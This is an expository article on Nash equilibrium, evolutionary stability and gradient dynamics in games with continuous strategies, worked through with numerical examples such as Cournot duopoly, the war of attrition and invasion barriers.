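# Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and dynamical analysis in games with continuous strategies

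## Games with continuous strategies and the three questions asked of them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which a player's result depends on what other players do as well as on its own choice. A player's options are its strategies, and its payoff is a number that measures how well it does. Introductory examples usually allow two or three strategies, such as cooperating or defecting. In many situations, though, a strategy is a number on a continuous scale, such as a factory's output, a worker's effort, an animal's body size, or the time an animal will persist in a contest. A player can then change its strategy slightly, and one can ask whether a small increase or decrease would raise its payoff.

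Economists generally measure payoffs by profit or the satisfaction of preferences, and biologists measure them by reproductive success. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) thought payoffs were easier to measure in biology, at least in principle, because money and injury are hard to place on one scale of human preference, whereas every outcome for an animal can be measured by its effect on reproduction.

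### Payoffs, best responses and gradients

Write π(x, y) for the payoff to an individual that uses strategy x while its opponent, or the population around it, uses y. A simple formula of this kind is

π(x, y) = ax² + bxy,

where a and b are fixed numbers. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, use it to show what changes when strategies become continuous. The term ax² depends only on the individual's own strategy, and bxy depends on both. Let x be any number from −10 to 10, and take x = 0 as the candidate solution.

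Suppose a = −1 and b = 1.5, and the opponent uses 4. Then x = 4 earns 8, x = 3 earns 9 and x = 2 earns 8. The payoff is highest at x = 3, so 3 is the best response to 4. Against an opponent at 0, the payoff is −x², so the best response to 0 is 0.

Biologists describe the same numbers in terms of a population. If nearly everyone uses 4, then 4 is the resident strategy, and a mutant is an individual with any other strategy. A mutant at 3 earns 9 among residents who earn 8, and one at 3.9 also does better than the residents, by a smaller margin. The fitness gradient, written π₁(x, x), is the rate at which a mutant's payoff rises as its strategy increases from the resident x. At x = 4 it equals −2, so lower strategies do better. A population that keeps moving in the direction of the gradient moves from 4 down towards 0, and the path it traces is a flow line. A flow line runs along the interval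 when there is only one number to track, and is a curve in a plane when there are two players with a number each.

The gradient measures what an individual gains by moving while everyone else stays put, so it can be a poor guide to what everyone gains by moving together. In the population at 4, each member earns 8, and a mutant that moves to 3 earns 9. Once everyone has moved to 3, each earns 4.5, and at 0 each earns nothing. Every step along this flow line benefits the individuals who take it first, but the population's average payoff falls steadily as the rest follow.

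### The three questions

One question is whether any player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, as a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy maximises its player's payoff while the others' strategies stay fixed. The equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone does worse. At a local Nash equilibrium, no player can gain from a small change alone, but a player might still gain from a large one.

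One can also ask whether a small share of mutants could do better than the residents. A population in which no single member can gain by switching strategy may still give way to a few mutants, because the mutants sometimes meet each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) illustrates this with an old strategy and a new one. Two individuals using the new strategy earn 2 each, and every other pair earns 1 each. If everyone uses the old strategy, a lone mutant earns 1 like everyone else, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But two mutants that meet earn 2 each, and from then on the new strategy spreads.

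Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, to rule such cases out. A strategy x* is an ESS if every mutant strategy y does worse against residents than residents do against each other, so that π(y, x*) < π(x*, x*). If these payoffs are equal, the mutant must do worse against other mutants than a resident does against mutants, so that π(y, y) < π(x*, y). Encounters with residents are compared first because they make up nearly all encounters when mutants are rare. In the fights that Maynard Smith and Price simulated on a computer, an animal that always attacked dangerously (a "Hawk") averaged 80 points against a timid "Mouse", which averaged 19.5. But Hawk is not an ESS, because Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other. A Mouse in a population of Hawks therefore does better than its neighbours, even though it loses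 every fight.

The invasion barrier is the share of the population that mutants must exceed before they earn a higher payoff than residents. Day and Taylor (2003) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games* that the ESS condition becomes the Nash condition when the mutants' share shrinks to zero. At that limit, mutants are too rare to affect anyone's surroundings.

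The last question is where strategies go from a given starting point. Answering it requires a rule for how strategies change, as well as the payoffs. Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. Under other rules, players follow the payoff gradient, switch to best responses or copy whoever does well. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) remarked that there are "undoubtedly many ways" to define such a process, and the choice can matter. In a three-strategy game they described, an ESS attracts nearby populations if births and deaths happen continuously, but not if generations are separate, because the population then overshoots.

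For the running example with a = −1 and b = 1.5, the three answers agree. No player gains by deviating alone from 0, rare mutants do worse than residents at 0, and the gradient leads back to 0. When b = 3, a lone deviant from 0 still earns −x², so 0 remains a strict Nash equilibrium. It also remains an ESS, because mutants that share some other strategy earn less than the residents as long as they make up less than a third of the population. But if the whole population has shifted to 4, its members earn 32, while a mutant at 5 earns 35 and a mutant at 3 earns 27, so the population moves further from 0. The ESS test considers a few individuals who may deviate a lot, while the gradient shows what happens after everyone has moved a little, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

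Conversely, evolution by small steps can carry a population to a point where every mutant has an advantage. With a = 1 and b = −3, a mutant playing any x other than 0 in a population at 0 earns x², which is more than the residents' zero, so 0 is neither a Nash equilibrium nor an ESS. But in a population at 4, the residents earn −32 and a mutant at 3 earns −27, so the gradient still leads towards 0.

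Writers use the term "ESS" inconsistently, which causes confusion. Many who study continuous strategies call any strategy an ESS if mutants cannot invade it. Day and Taylor reserve the term for a condition that also partly reflects whether the population returns to the strategy after a shift. Cressman and Apaloo avoid the ambiguity by writing "strict Nash equilibrium" instead.

### Separate players and a single population

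The notation π(x, y) is used in two settings that are easy to confuse. In the first, distinct players each have their own strategy. Firm 1 chooses x₁, firm 2 chooses x₂, and both numbers are needed to describe the situation. The firms may have different costs and so different payoff functions. Nash (1950) uses this setting in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. One list of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first list is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a list that counters itself.

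In the other setting, there is one population whose members share one strategy set and one payoff function, so no member is "player 1". If all members behave alike, a single number x describes the population, and x enters the payoff twice, as the individual's own strategy and as the strategy of everyone it meets. The second argument, y, can be the strategy of one randomly met opponent or the population's average strategy. Day and Taylor use the average, an assumption biologists call "playing the field". In the running example, both interpretations give the same result because the payoff is linear in y.

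The same formula can give different results for a population and for two separate players. With a = −1 and b = −3, a population at 4 has a gradient of −20 and moves back to 0. Suppose instead that two separate players start at 4 and −4, and each moves in the direction that raises its own payoff. The player at 4 has a gradient of +4 and moves up, while the player at −4 has a gradient of −4 and moves down. They move apart until they reach the ends of the interval, at 10 and −10. That pair is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by moving back alone. A uniform population cannot reach this state because all its members play the same strategy. Even a population split evenly between 10 and −10 would not last, because its members would meet both kinds, face an average of 0, and do best by playing 0.

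Unlike the pair of players, the population has no way to tell who takes which part. Maynard Smith showed that a visible difference between contestants can supply one. If each animal can see which of the two arrived first at a territory, the rule "persist if first, retreat at once if second" can be stable, even when arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. The reverse rule can also be stable. A population whose members can recognise roles behaves in this respect like a set of separate players.

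Nash himself connected the settings in an unpublished part of his doctoral dissertation, which the economist Jörgen Weibull describes in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues. In the usual reading, rational players who know the whole game play it once. Nash also offered a "mass-action" reading, in which each position in the game has its own large population, such as buyers or sellers, and one randomly drawn member of each population plays. The participants don't need to know the game's structure. They only learn from experience which strategies do well, and if their behaviour settles down, the average behaviour in each population forms part of an equilibrium. Most evolutionary models instead use a single population whose members play one another.

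### Four situations and the question each one calls for

Before choosing a test it helps to settle who deviates, how many do so, how far they go and what stays fixed meanwhile.

| Situation | Who deviates | How many | How far | What stays fixed | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms that calculate | One firm | One of two | Any distance | The other firm's output | Can one firm gain alone? (Nash) |
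| A large animal population | Mutants | A small share | Any distance, or a little if mutations have small effects | The residents' strategy | Can rare mutants do better? (ESS) Then: does the gradient lead there? |
| A handful of firms that copy the most profitable | One firm that experiments | One of a few, never a tiny share | Any distance | The other firms' outputs, until they copy; their profits change at once | Does the deviator earn more than its rivals? |
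| Two programs that adjust by gradient steps | Both | All | One small step at a time | The other's number, only while each program computes its step | Where does the process go? (dynamics) |

Consider a market in which the price equals 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two firms that each produce 4 sell at a price of 4 and earn 16 apiece. If one firm alone moves to 3 or 5, it earns 15, and larger moves reduce its profit further. Firms that know the demand and can do this arithmetic therefore have a reason to stay at 4. The Nash test has to cover the whole interval of possible outputs, because a firm that calculates can find a profitable large change even when smaller ones would lower its profit. This reasoning depends heavily on what the firms know, and Nash called the reading with rational players "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

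Animals need not calculate their strategies, because they inherit them and selection favours those that earn more. Maynard Smith and Price analysed a contest in which the strategy is a continuous number, the cost an animal will bear before it gives up. The more persistent animal wins a prize worth v, and both pay the cost at which the other one quits. If v = 10 and every animal stops at 3, each wins half its contests and earns 2 on average. A mutant that stops at 3.1 wins every time and earns 7. Persistence therefore rises, but once the common limit passes 5 the residents lose more than they win, and a mutant that leaves at once, for a payoff of 0, does better. No single limit is an ESS, but a spread of limits with density (1/v)e^(−x/v) is stable, either because animals differ or because each animal varies from contest to contest. The payoff jumps where one animal's limit passes the other's,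 so the gradient question cannot be posed for this game, although the rare-mutant question can be answered. Cressman and Apaloo note that gradient methods are not used on it.

When firms copy whichever firm earns the most, a deviation can spread even if it lowers the deviating firm's own profit, as long as it lowers its rivals' profits more. If a third firm joins the market above and each produces 3, the price is 3, each earns 9, and no firm can gain by changing its output alone. If one firm produces 4 anyway, the price drops to 2, and that firm earns 8 while its rivals earn 6. Its profit has fallen, but it is now the most profitable firm, so the others copy it. When all three produce 4, the price is zero and nobody earns anything. A firm that then cuts back to 3 raises its own profit from 0 to 3, but its rivals now earn 4, so nobody follows. Firms that only copy the most profitable firm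 thus leave the Nash equilibrium and stay at an output from which each could gain by deviating. This effect depends on the number of firms being small. In a very large population, one firm hardly affects its rivals' profits, so earning more than before is practically the same as earning more than the rest.

Copying is also limited because, as Weibull points out, a strategy that nobody uses cannot spread by imitation, however profitable it would be. If all firms start with the same output and none ever experiments, they keep producing it, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In a large population, copying can lead to the replicator equation. Cressman and Apaloo credit the economist Karl Schlag with a rule that does this, in which an individual looks at another at random and, if the other earns more, switches to its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

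When two programs adjust by gradient steps, each computes how its payoff would change if the other's number stayed where it is, and then both numbers move. Neither a lone deviant nor a rare mutant describes this process, which drove the players at 4 and −4 apart even though 0 for both was a strict Nash equilibrium. A point where both gradients are zero also need not be an equilibrium. With a = 1, two programs that start exactly at 0 stay there, even though each could gain by moving in either direction. The length of the step matters too. With a = −1 and b = 0, the other program has no influence and 0 is the best strategy, but a step equal to the gradient takes a program from 4 to −4 and back again forever.

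### Origins

Nash published the equilibrium concept in 1950 and the fuller theory in 1951, with a proof that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The mass-action interpretation appeared only in his dissertation, which may help explain why Maynard Smith and Price did not at first know how close their 1973 ESS was to Nash's concept, as Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein recount in the contribution to Kuhn and colleagues. Maynard Smith and Price had drawn partly on game theory and partly on earlier work on sex ratios. Neither Nash equilibrium nor the ESS came with a rule for how a population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker supplied one in 1978, now called the replicator equation, for games with finitely many strategies. They proved that an ESS is stable under it except in degenerate cases, but that a stable state need not be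 an ESS. In 1983 Ilan Eshel, who had worked on the problem with Uzi Motro two years before, saw that continuous strategies need a further condition: when the whole population has shifted slightly away from the candidate, mutants slightly nearer to it must do better than the residents, and mutants slightly further away must do worse. Eshel called a strategy that meets both this condition and the older one continuously stable. The example with a = −1 and b = 3 fails the new condition. Eshel, Motro and Sansone (1997), in *Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence*, later modelled repeated small mutations and selection along one continuous scale, and showed that the strategies stable in the long run are the continuously stable ones.

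## Finding Nash equilibria from best responses

At a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so we can find equilibria by working out each player's best responses and looking for strategies that are best responses to each other. When strategies are numbers and payoffs change smoothly, we can do most of this with calculus. But calculus can miss equilibria and can also produce points that are not equilibria, so we still need to check for both after finding where the best-response curves cross.

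1. Hold the other players' strategies fixed and find the strategy that maximises each player's payoff. Away from the ends of the interval, this means setting the derivative of the payoff in the player's own strategy to zero.
2. Draw each player's best response as a curve, with one point for every strategy the other player might use.
3. Find where the curves cross.
4. At each crossing, check that the second derivative in the player's own strategy is negative. If it is positive, the player is at a minimum.
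5. Check the ends of the interval, where a strategy can be best even though the derivative is not zero.
6. Compare the payoff at each candidate with the payoffs from strategies far away.

### Two firms choosing outputs

The idea is much older than Nash. According to *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011), it first appeared in an 1838 study of competing producers by the French economist Augustin Cournot. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, Cournot imagined two owners of identical springs who sell to the same market. Neither can set the other's output, so each can only choose the output that earns the most given what the other produces. Cournot wrote this condition as one equation per owner, drew the equations as curves, and took the point where they cross as the solution.

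Take the market from the previous section, where the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂ and production costs nothing. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). Its derivative in q₁ is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂, which is zero when

q₁ = 6 − q₂/2.

Firm 1 therefore produces 6 units if it has the market to itself, and half a unit less for every unit Firm 2 produces. Firm 2's best response has the same form. The two lines cross where q = 6 − q/2, so each firm produces 4 units and earns a profit of 16 at a price of 4.

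The second derivative of profit is −2 at every output, so the profit curve has a single peak and no distant output gives a higher profit. In this game, the second-derivative check therefore also rules out profitable distant deviations.

If the rival produces more than 12, the formula gives an impossible negative output. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on competition between a few firms, sets the best response to zero in that case. If production is free and the price cannot fall below zero, there are also extra equilibria in which both firms produce 12 or more. The price is then zero whatever either firm does alone, so neither can gain by changing its output. Any production cost removes these equilibria, because a firm that earns nothing would then save money by stopping production.

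A capacity limit creates another kind of end point. Suppose firm 1 can make at most 2 units. Firm 2's best response to 2 is 5. Firm 1's best response to 5 would be 3.5 without the limit, so it produces its maximum of 2. The equilibrium is therefore 2 and 5, with a price of 5 and profits of 10 and 25. Cournot treated such producers the same way, dropping their equations and taking their output as given.

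If both firms produce 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18, instead of the 16 it earns at equilibrium. But the best response to 3 is 4.5, and a firm that switches to it earns 20.25 while its rival's profit falls to 13.5. Cournot concluded that the owners could keep to the more profitable outputs only "by means of a formal engagement". The Nash condition only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone, so an equilibrium can leave all the players worse off than some other combination of strategies would.

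The gap grows with the number of firms. With n identical firms, each produces 12/(n + 1) in equilibrium, and the price is also 12/(n + 1). Ten firms earn about 1.19 each, or roughly 12 in total, but they could share 36 by jointly producing 6.

### Where the derivative misleads

Setting the derivative to zero found the equilibrium in the Cournot game, but it misses two equilibria in the running example, π(x, y) = ax² + bxy. Suppose two separate players choose numbers between −10 and 10, with a = −1 and b = 3. The derivative of a player's payoff is −2x + 3y, so the best response to y is 1.5y when that falls within the interval, and the two best-response lines cross only at 0. The formula gives 15 as the response to 10, but the interval ends at 10, so the best available response is 10. Both players choosing 10 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both choosing −10.

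At the upper of these equilibria the derivative is −20 + 30 = 10, so each player would go higher if the interval allowed it. In general, the derivative must be zero at an equilibrium inside the interval, but it may be positive at the top end and negative at the bottom end. Solving only for zero derivatives would find just one of the three equilibria here.

The opposite mistake is to accept a point just because the derivative is zero there, as it is at 0 in the running example with a = 1, where every deviation gains. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) gives the exact conditions. If every player's derivative is zero and every second derivative is negative, the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium. Conversely, at any local equilibrium inside the interval, the derivatives are zero and no second derivative is positive. (The paper has players minimise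 costs, so its signs are reversed.)

These conditions are inconclusive when a second derivative is exactly zero. For example, the payoffs −x⁴ and x⁴ both have zero first and second derivatives at 0, but 0 is the best strategy under the first and the worst under the second. Settling such cases requires examining the payoffs themselves. They are rare, however. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) cites a result that, in sufficiently smooth games, local equilibria typically pass the strict test and survive small changes in the payoffs.

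Even a point that passes the strict test may fail against a large deviation. Suppose that a player who moves from 0 to x, while the opponent stays at 0, earns

−x² + x⁴.

The second derivative at 0 is −2, so 0 is a strict local equilibrium. A deviation to 0.5 earns about −0.19. The payoff reaches its lowest value, −0.25, at about 0.71, then rises back to zero at x = 1. A deviation to 1.5 earns about 2.81. So 0 is a full Nash equilibrium if the available strategies run from −0.9 to 0.9, but not if they run from −1.5 to 1.5. The derivatives at 0 are the same for both ranges, so they can't show whether 0 is a full equilibrium.

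### When an equilibrium exists

It would be useful to know in advance whether there is anything to find. For many games a theorem that Gérard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg published in separate papers in 1952 settles the matter. It has three conditions:

- Each player's strategy set is compact and convex. For a single number, this means a bounded interval that includes its ends.
- Payoffs are continuous, so a tiny change in anyone's strategy never makes a payoff jump.
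- Each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, which means that its graph never bends upwards.

Under these conditions there is at least one Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. The version of this result in *A Primer on Strategic Games* needs only quasi-concavity, a weaker condition under which the payoff may curve upwards but never dips between two higher points.

When two firms have the same payoff function, a graph shows why. It plots a firm's best response against its rival's output, along with the diagonal where the two are equal. The best-response curve cannot be below the diagonal at the left end of the interval or above it at the right end. If the curve is unbroken, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the output at that point is a best response to itself.

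Games with more players or more complicated strategies need a more general result, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Mathä (2013) goes through the proof in *Dynamics for games with continuous strategy sets*. Compactness and continuity ensure that a best response always exists. Concavity ensures that if two strategies are both best responses, every strategy between them is too. Continuity also ensures that the limit of a sequence of best responses is itself a best response.

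A game can have several equilibria even when each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy. The running example with a = −1 and b = 3 satisfies every condition and has three equilibria. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that a stronger form of concavity guarantees a unique equilibrium. Rosen also allowed a player's available strategies to depend on what the others choose, as when several firms draw on one limited supply.

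Without concavity, a game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose a pursuer and an evader each pick a position between −1 and 1. The evader earns the square of the distance between them, and the pursuer loses the same amount. The pursuer's best response is to match the evader's position, while the evader's is to pick whichever end is further from the pursuer. The evader's best response therefore jumps from 1 to −1 as the pursuer's position rises past 0. The pursuer's best-response curve passes through this gap, so the two curves never meet.

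Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, suggest looking for local equilibria when payoffs are not concave, as they say is typical in machine learning. That is often sensible, but the game between the pursuer and the evader has no local equilibrium either. The pursuer can gain by moving slightly closer unless the two positions coincide, and when they coincide, the evader can gain by moving slightly away.

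Randomising helps. If the evader picks −1 or 1 by tossing a coin and the pursuer stays at 0, neither can gain by changing strategy. The evader earns 1 at either end and less anywhere else. The pursuer loses 1 on average by staying at 0 and 1 + y² by moving to y. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that an equilibrium always exists when players may randomise, strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous. The payoffs need not be concave, because a player's average payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in the probabilities it chooses.

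Discontinuous payoffs remove this guarantee too. Suppose two firms set prices instead of outputs, production is free, customers buy 12 − p units at the lower price p, and firms with equal prices share the sales. If one firm charges 4, the other earns 16 by matching it, 31.96 by charging 3.99 and slightly more by charging 3.999. Profit keeps rising as the price approaches 4 from below but halves at 4, so there is no best response to 4.

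This game still has an equilibrium. If both firms charge zero, neither can gain by raising its price, because it would sell nothing. The MIT OpenCourseWare chapter proves that no other pair of prices is an equilibrium. The chapter also covers the case where prices must be in whole pennies, with a minimum of one penny. The smallest possible undercut is then a penny, so best responses exist again, and the only equilibrium has both firms charging the minimum.

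If neither firm can serve the whole market, a firm with the higher price keeps some customers, and there may be no equilibrium in definite prices. Partha Dasgupta and Maskin proved that an equilibrium in randomised prices still exists in this case, using a theorem for certain kinds of discontinuous game. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list auctions and contests among the other important games that need such theorems. But some discontinuous games have no equilibrium of any kind. Suppose each player names a number from 0 to 1 and earns that number, except that naming 1 earns nothing. Every strategy, random or not, earns less than 1 on average, so a player could always earn more by naming a number between that average and 1.

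### An equilibrium that is a distribution

Neither theorem applies to the war of attrition (Maynard Smith, 1974), the contest of persistence from the previous section, because its payoffs are discontinuous and there is no upper limit on how long a contestant may wait. The game still has equilibria, and we can find them by direct calculation.

Let the prize be worth V, and measure waiting time by the payoff lost, so that both contestants lose the shorter of the two waiting times. If both always waited the same fixed time, either could win every contest by waiting slightly longer, so contestants must randomise their waiting times in any symmetric equilibrium.

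*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) describes how to find such an equilibrium. Every waiting time that a contestant sometimes uses must have the same payoff against the opponent's distribution, since otherwise the contestant would do better by dropping those with lower payoffs. One therefore looks for a distribution that makes all of these waiting times equally good.

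Suppose the contest is still going on and the opponent gives up at a rate r. Waiting a short time d longer costs d and wins the prize with probability rd, so it brings in Vrd on average. Cost and gain are equal only if r = 1/V. If F(x) is the probability that the opponent has given up by time x, and f(x) is the corresponding density, this condition becomes

f(x) / (1 − F(x)) = 1/V.

Its solution is F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/V), with density e^(−x/V)/V.

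If V = 10, a contestant gives up at a rate of 10% per unit of cost, however long the contest has lasted. Half of all chosen waiting times are below about 6.9, but 37% are above 10, so a contestant will sometimes incur a cost greater than the value of the prize. Staying is still reasonable at that point, because the cost already incurred is lost whether the contestant stays or leaves, and the expected gain from waiting a moment longer covers the added cost.

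The University of Helsinki course notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) show that the expected payoff at this equilibrium is zero. A contestant that leaves at once gains and loses nothing, and every other waiting time must give the same expected payoff. With V = 10, each contestant wins half the contests, so its average winnings are 5. Contests last 5 units on average, so each contestant's average cost is also 5, and their combined cost equals the value of the prize.

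Every waiting time earns zero against this distribution, so a player who deviates neither gains nor loses, and the equilibrium is not strict. Maynard Smith and Parker therefore check evolutionary stability separately, by seeing how each alternative fares against itself.

The distribution is also not the only equilibrium if the contestants are separate players who can behave differently. Suppose one always leaves at once and the other is prepared to wait for at least V. The first could win only by waiting so long that it lost at least as much as the prize is worth, so it can't gain by staying, and the other gets the prize without waiting. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out all the equilibria for a general class of such games. Besides those in which one player leaves immediately, there can be a family in which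 one player leaves at the start with some probability and, if it doesn't, both then leave at random times. In the game with V = 10, suppose player A leaves at the start 40% of the time and after that both leave at the usual rate. Player A gets 0 and player B gets 4 on average, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

### Why the test is static

All of these calculations compare payoffs while everyone else's strategies stay fixed. In that sense the Nash test is static, with no time and no rule for what players do next. The running example has three equilibria and the war of attrition has infinitely many, and the test gives no reason to expect one over another.

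Sometimes reasoning alone leads players to an equilibrium. The MIT OpenCourseWare chapter shows this for the Cournot game with two firms and negligible production costs. A firm has no reason to produce more than 6, whatever its rival does. If both firms know this, neither has a reason to produce less than 3, the best response to 6. Neither should then produce more than 4.5, or less than 3.75, and the range keeps shrinking until only 4 is left. With three firms, the argument rules out nothing after the first round. If a firm's two rivals each produce 6, they fill the whole market and its best response is to produce nothing, so every output from 0 to 6 remains reasonable. The equilibrium is 3 units each, but the firms can't deduce it just from the fact that everyone is rational.

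Cournot also said that the crossing point was stable. If one owner strayed from it by mistake, the two would adjust their outputs in response to each other, in smaller and smaller steps, until they returned to it. He drew a second diagram in which the curves cross the other way round and the same process leads away from the crossing, then argued that the demand for a product could never produce such curves. Both crossings satisfy the Nash condition, so the equilibrium equations alone can't show whether the process leads back to a crossing.

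In the running example, the test holds the opponent at 0, where the term bxy vanishes, so it gives the same result for every value of b. But b measures how much one player's incentive changes when the other moves, and once both players have left 0, their next moves depend on b.

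## Testing whether rare mutants can invade

Unlike a lone deviant, mutants in a population occasionally meet each other, so the test for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) includes encounters with other mutants as well as with residents. In the running example, π(x, y) = ax² + bxy, the payoffs mutants get against each other depend on b.

### The test step by step

Take a large population whose members meet in random pairs. A share ε of them are mutants using y, and the rest are residents using x*. Every individual, whichever strategy it uses, meets a mutant with probability ε and a resident with probability 1 − ε. The average payoffs are therefore

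- for a mutant, (1 − ε)π(y, x*) + επ(y, y)
- for a resident, (1 − ε)π(x*, x*) + επ(x*, y).

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting terms gives the mutants' advantage:

(1 − ε)[π(y, x*) − π(x*, x*)] + ε[π(y, y) − π(x*, y)].

The first bracket compares the two strategies' payoffs against a resident, and the second compares their payoffs against a mutant. The strategy x* is an ESS if, for every mutant strategy y, the mutant's advantage is negative whenever ε is small enough.

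The first bracket is the Nash comparison, which is never positive if x* is a best response to itself. When ε is 1%, 99 of every 100 encounters are with residents, so the first bracket has 99 times the weight of the second. Suppose a mutant's payoff is 16 lower than a resident's when the opponent is a resident, and 32 higher when the opponent is a mutant. The mutant's average payoff is then 15.52 below the residents'. As mutants become rarer, the first bracket's weight grows, so its sign eventually determines the result unless the bracket is exactly zero. If it is zero, the sign of the second bracket determines the result, however rare the mutants are.

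A strict Nash equilibrium therefore always passes, and a strategy that is not a Nash equilibrium always fails. We only need to look at how mutants do against each other when some mutant does as well against the residents as the residents do against each other.

The ESS test concerns a population and not one player's choice, though it can look like the Nash test with a tie-breaking rule added. The second bracket is irrelevant to a player who deviates alone, because nobody else has made the same change. A player deciding whether to deviate also compares its own payoff before and after, whereas mutants spread if they earn more than the residents earn at the same time. The two comparisons give nearly the same result in a large population but can give opposite results in a small one.

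Cressman and Apaloo show that when only the two strategies are present, a sufficiently small group of mutants dies out over time if and only if x* passes the test. This holds under any rule by which a strategy's share grows exactly when that strategy earns more than the other. Populations with several kinds of mutant need a separate analysis.

### Invasion barriers in the running example

Let the residents use 0 and the mutants use some other number x. The residents earn 0 against everyone. A mutant earns ax² against a resident and (a + b)x² against another mutant, so the mutants' advantage is

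(1 − ε)ax² + ε(a + b)x² = x²(a + εb).

If a is negative, this is negative for small ε, and 0 is an ESS whatever the value of b. If b is also large enough, the advantage becomes positive once the mutants' share passes

ε = −a/b,

which is the invasion barrier. With a = −1, the barrier is two thirds when b = 1.5 and one third when b = 3. When b is 1 or less, mutants never get ahead at any share below 100%.

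When b = 3, mutants at 4 that make up a fifth of the population have an average payoff of −6.4, compared with 0 for the residents, so their share falls. If they make up half, their average payoff is 8, and their share rises until they have replaced the residents. The factor x² cancels when we solve for the barrier, so mutants at 0.1 and mutants at 10 need the same share to do better than the residents, although those at 0.1 gain or lose much less.

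The ESS test only requires a barrier above zero, but the size of the barrier can matter in practice. Migrants who made up 40% of the population would die out when b = 1.5 and take over when b = 3, even though 0 passes the ESS test in both cases. In this game, the fitness gradient points toward 0 when the barrier is above one half and away from 0 when it is below.

### Mutants that tie with the residents

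With a = 0, the payoff is bxy. Every mutant then earns 0 against residents at 0, as residents do, so the first bracket is zero. Mutants at x earn bx² against each other, while a resident that meets one earns nothing. If b = 1, mutants do better than residents as soon as two mutants can meet, so 0 is a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS. If b = −1, each mutant loses x² when it meets another, so no group of mutants that share a strategy can invade.

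The war of attrition is a more important case, since every fixed waiting time ties with its equilibrium distribution. Take a prize of 10 and mutants that always wait 6.93. When two of them meet, each wins half the time but always has a waiting cost of 6.93, for an average payoff of −1.93. A resident that meets one also wins half the time, but averages 0 because it often gives up early in the contests it loses. The residents' lead is therefore 1.93, the smallest they have against any fixed waiting time. Against mutants that leave at once, their lead is 5, because a resident takes the whole prize of 10, while two such mutants share it and get 5 each.

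### Nearby mutants and distant ones

The full ESS test covers every available strategy. Day and Taylor note that one can also restrict it to mutants close to the resident. For smooth payoffs and an x* inside the interval, the restricted test reduces to the second-derivative test of the previous section, with π₁ = 0 and π₁₁ < 0.

A strategy can pass this local test and fail the full one, as 0 does when a deviant playing x earns −x² + x⁴. If offspring differ only slightly from their parents, the local test may be enough, since distant mutants will not appear directly. It is not enough if mutants can arrive from another population with different strategies, or if a firm can experiment with any output.

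The size of the barrier against nearby mutants follows from the same derivatives. If a mutant differs from x* by a small amount h, the mutants' advantage is approximately

h²(½π₁₁ + επ₁₂),

where π₁₂ measures how much a rise in the opponent's strategy increases the payoff from raising one's own. If π₁₁ is negative and π₁₂ is positive, setting this to zero gives −π₁₁/(2π₁₂). (A result above 1 means that mutants never get ahead.) In the running example π₁₁ = 2a and π₁₂ = b, which gives −a/b again.

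This formula also shows where trouble can arise. If π₁₁ is zero, the barrier can shrink to nothing as mutants get closer to the resident. van Veelen and Spreij (2008), in *Evolution in games with a continuous action space*, discuss an example that the economists Jörg Oechssler and Frank Riedel devised, with the payoff

π(x, y) = −x⁴ + 4xy.

Mutants at x in a population at 0 have an advantage of x²(4ε − x²), so the barrier is x²/4. This is 25% for mutants at 1, 0.25% for mutants at 0.1, and 0.0025% for mutants at 0.01. Each barrier is above zero, so 0 is an ESS. But if mutants start at 1% of the population, every strategy between 0 and 0.2 can invade.

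The definition of an ESS allows this because it lets the threshold for "small enough" differ between mutants. A stricter definition requires a uniform invasion barrier, a single population share below which every mutant does worse than the residents. With finitely many strategies every ESS has such a barrier, but with continuous strategies it may not. van Veelen and Spreij also proved that if payoffs are continuous and the strategy set is bounded and includes its endpoints, barriers can shrink to zero only for mutants whose strategies approach the ESS.

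### Random pairs and playing the field

When individuals play the field instead of meeting in pairs, as when a tree competes for light with all the plants around it, an individual's payoff often depends on the population's average strategy. If a fraction ε of the population are mutants playing y and the rest are residents playing x*, that average is (1 − ε)x* + εy, and the test compares the payoffs of mutants and residents against this average.

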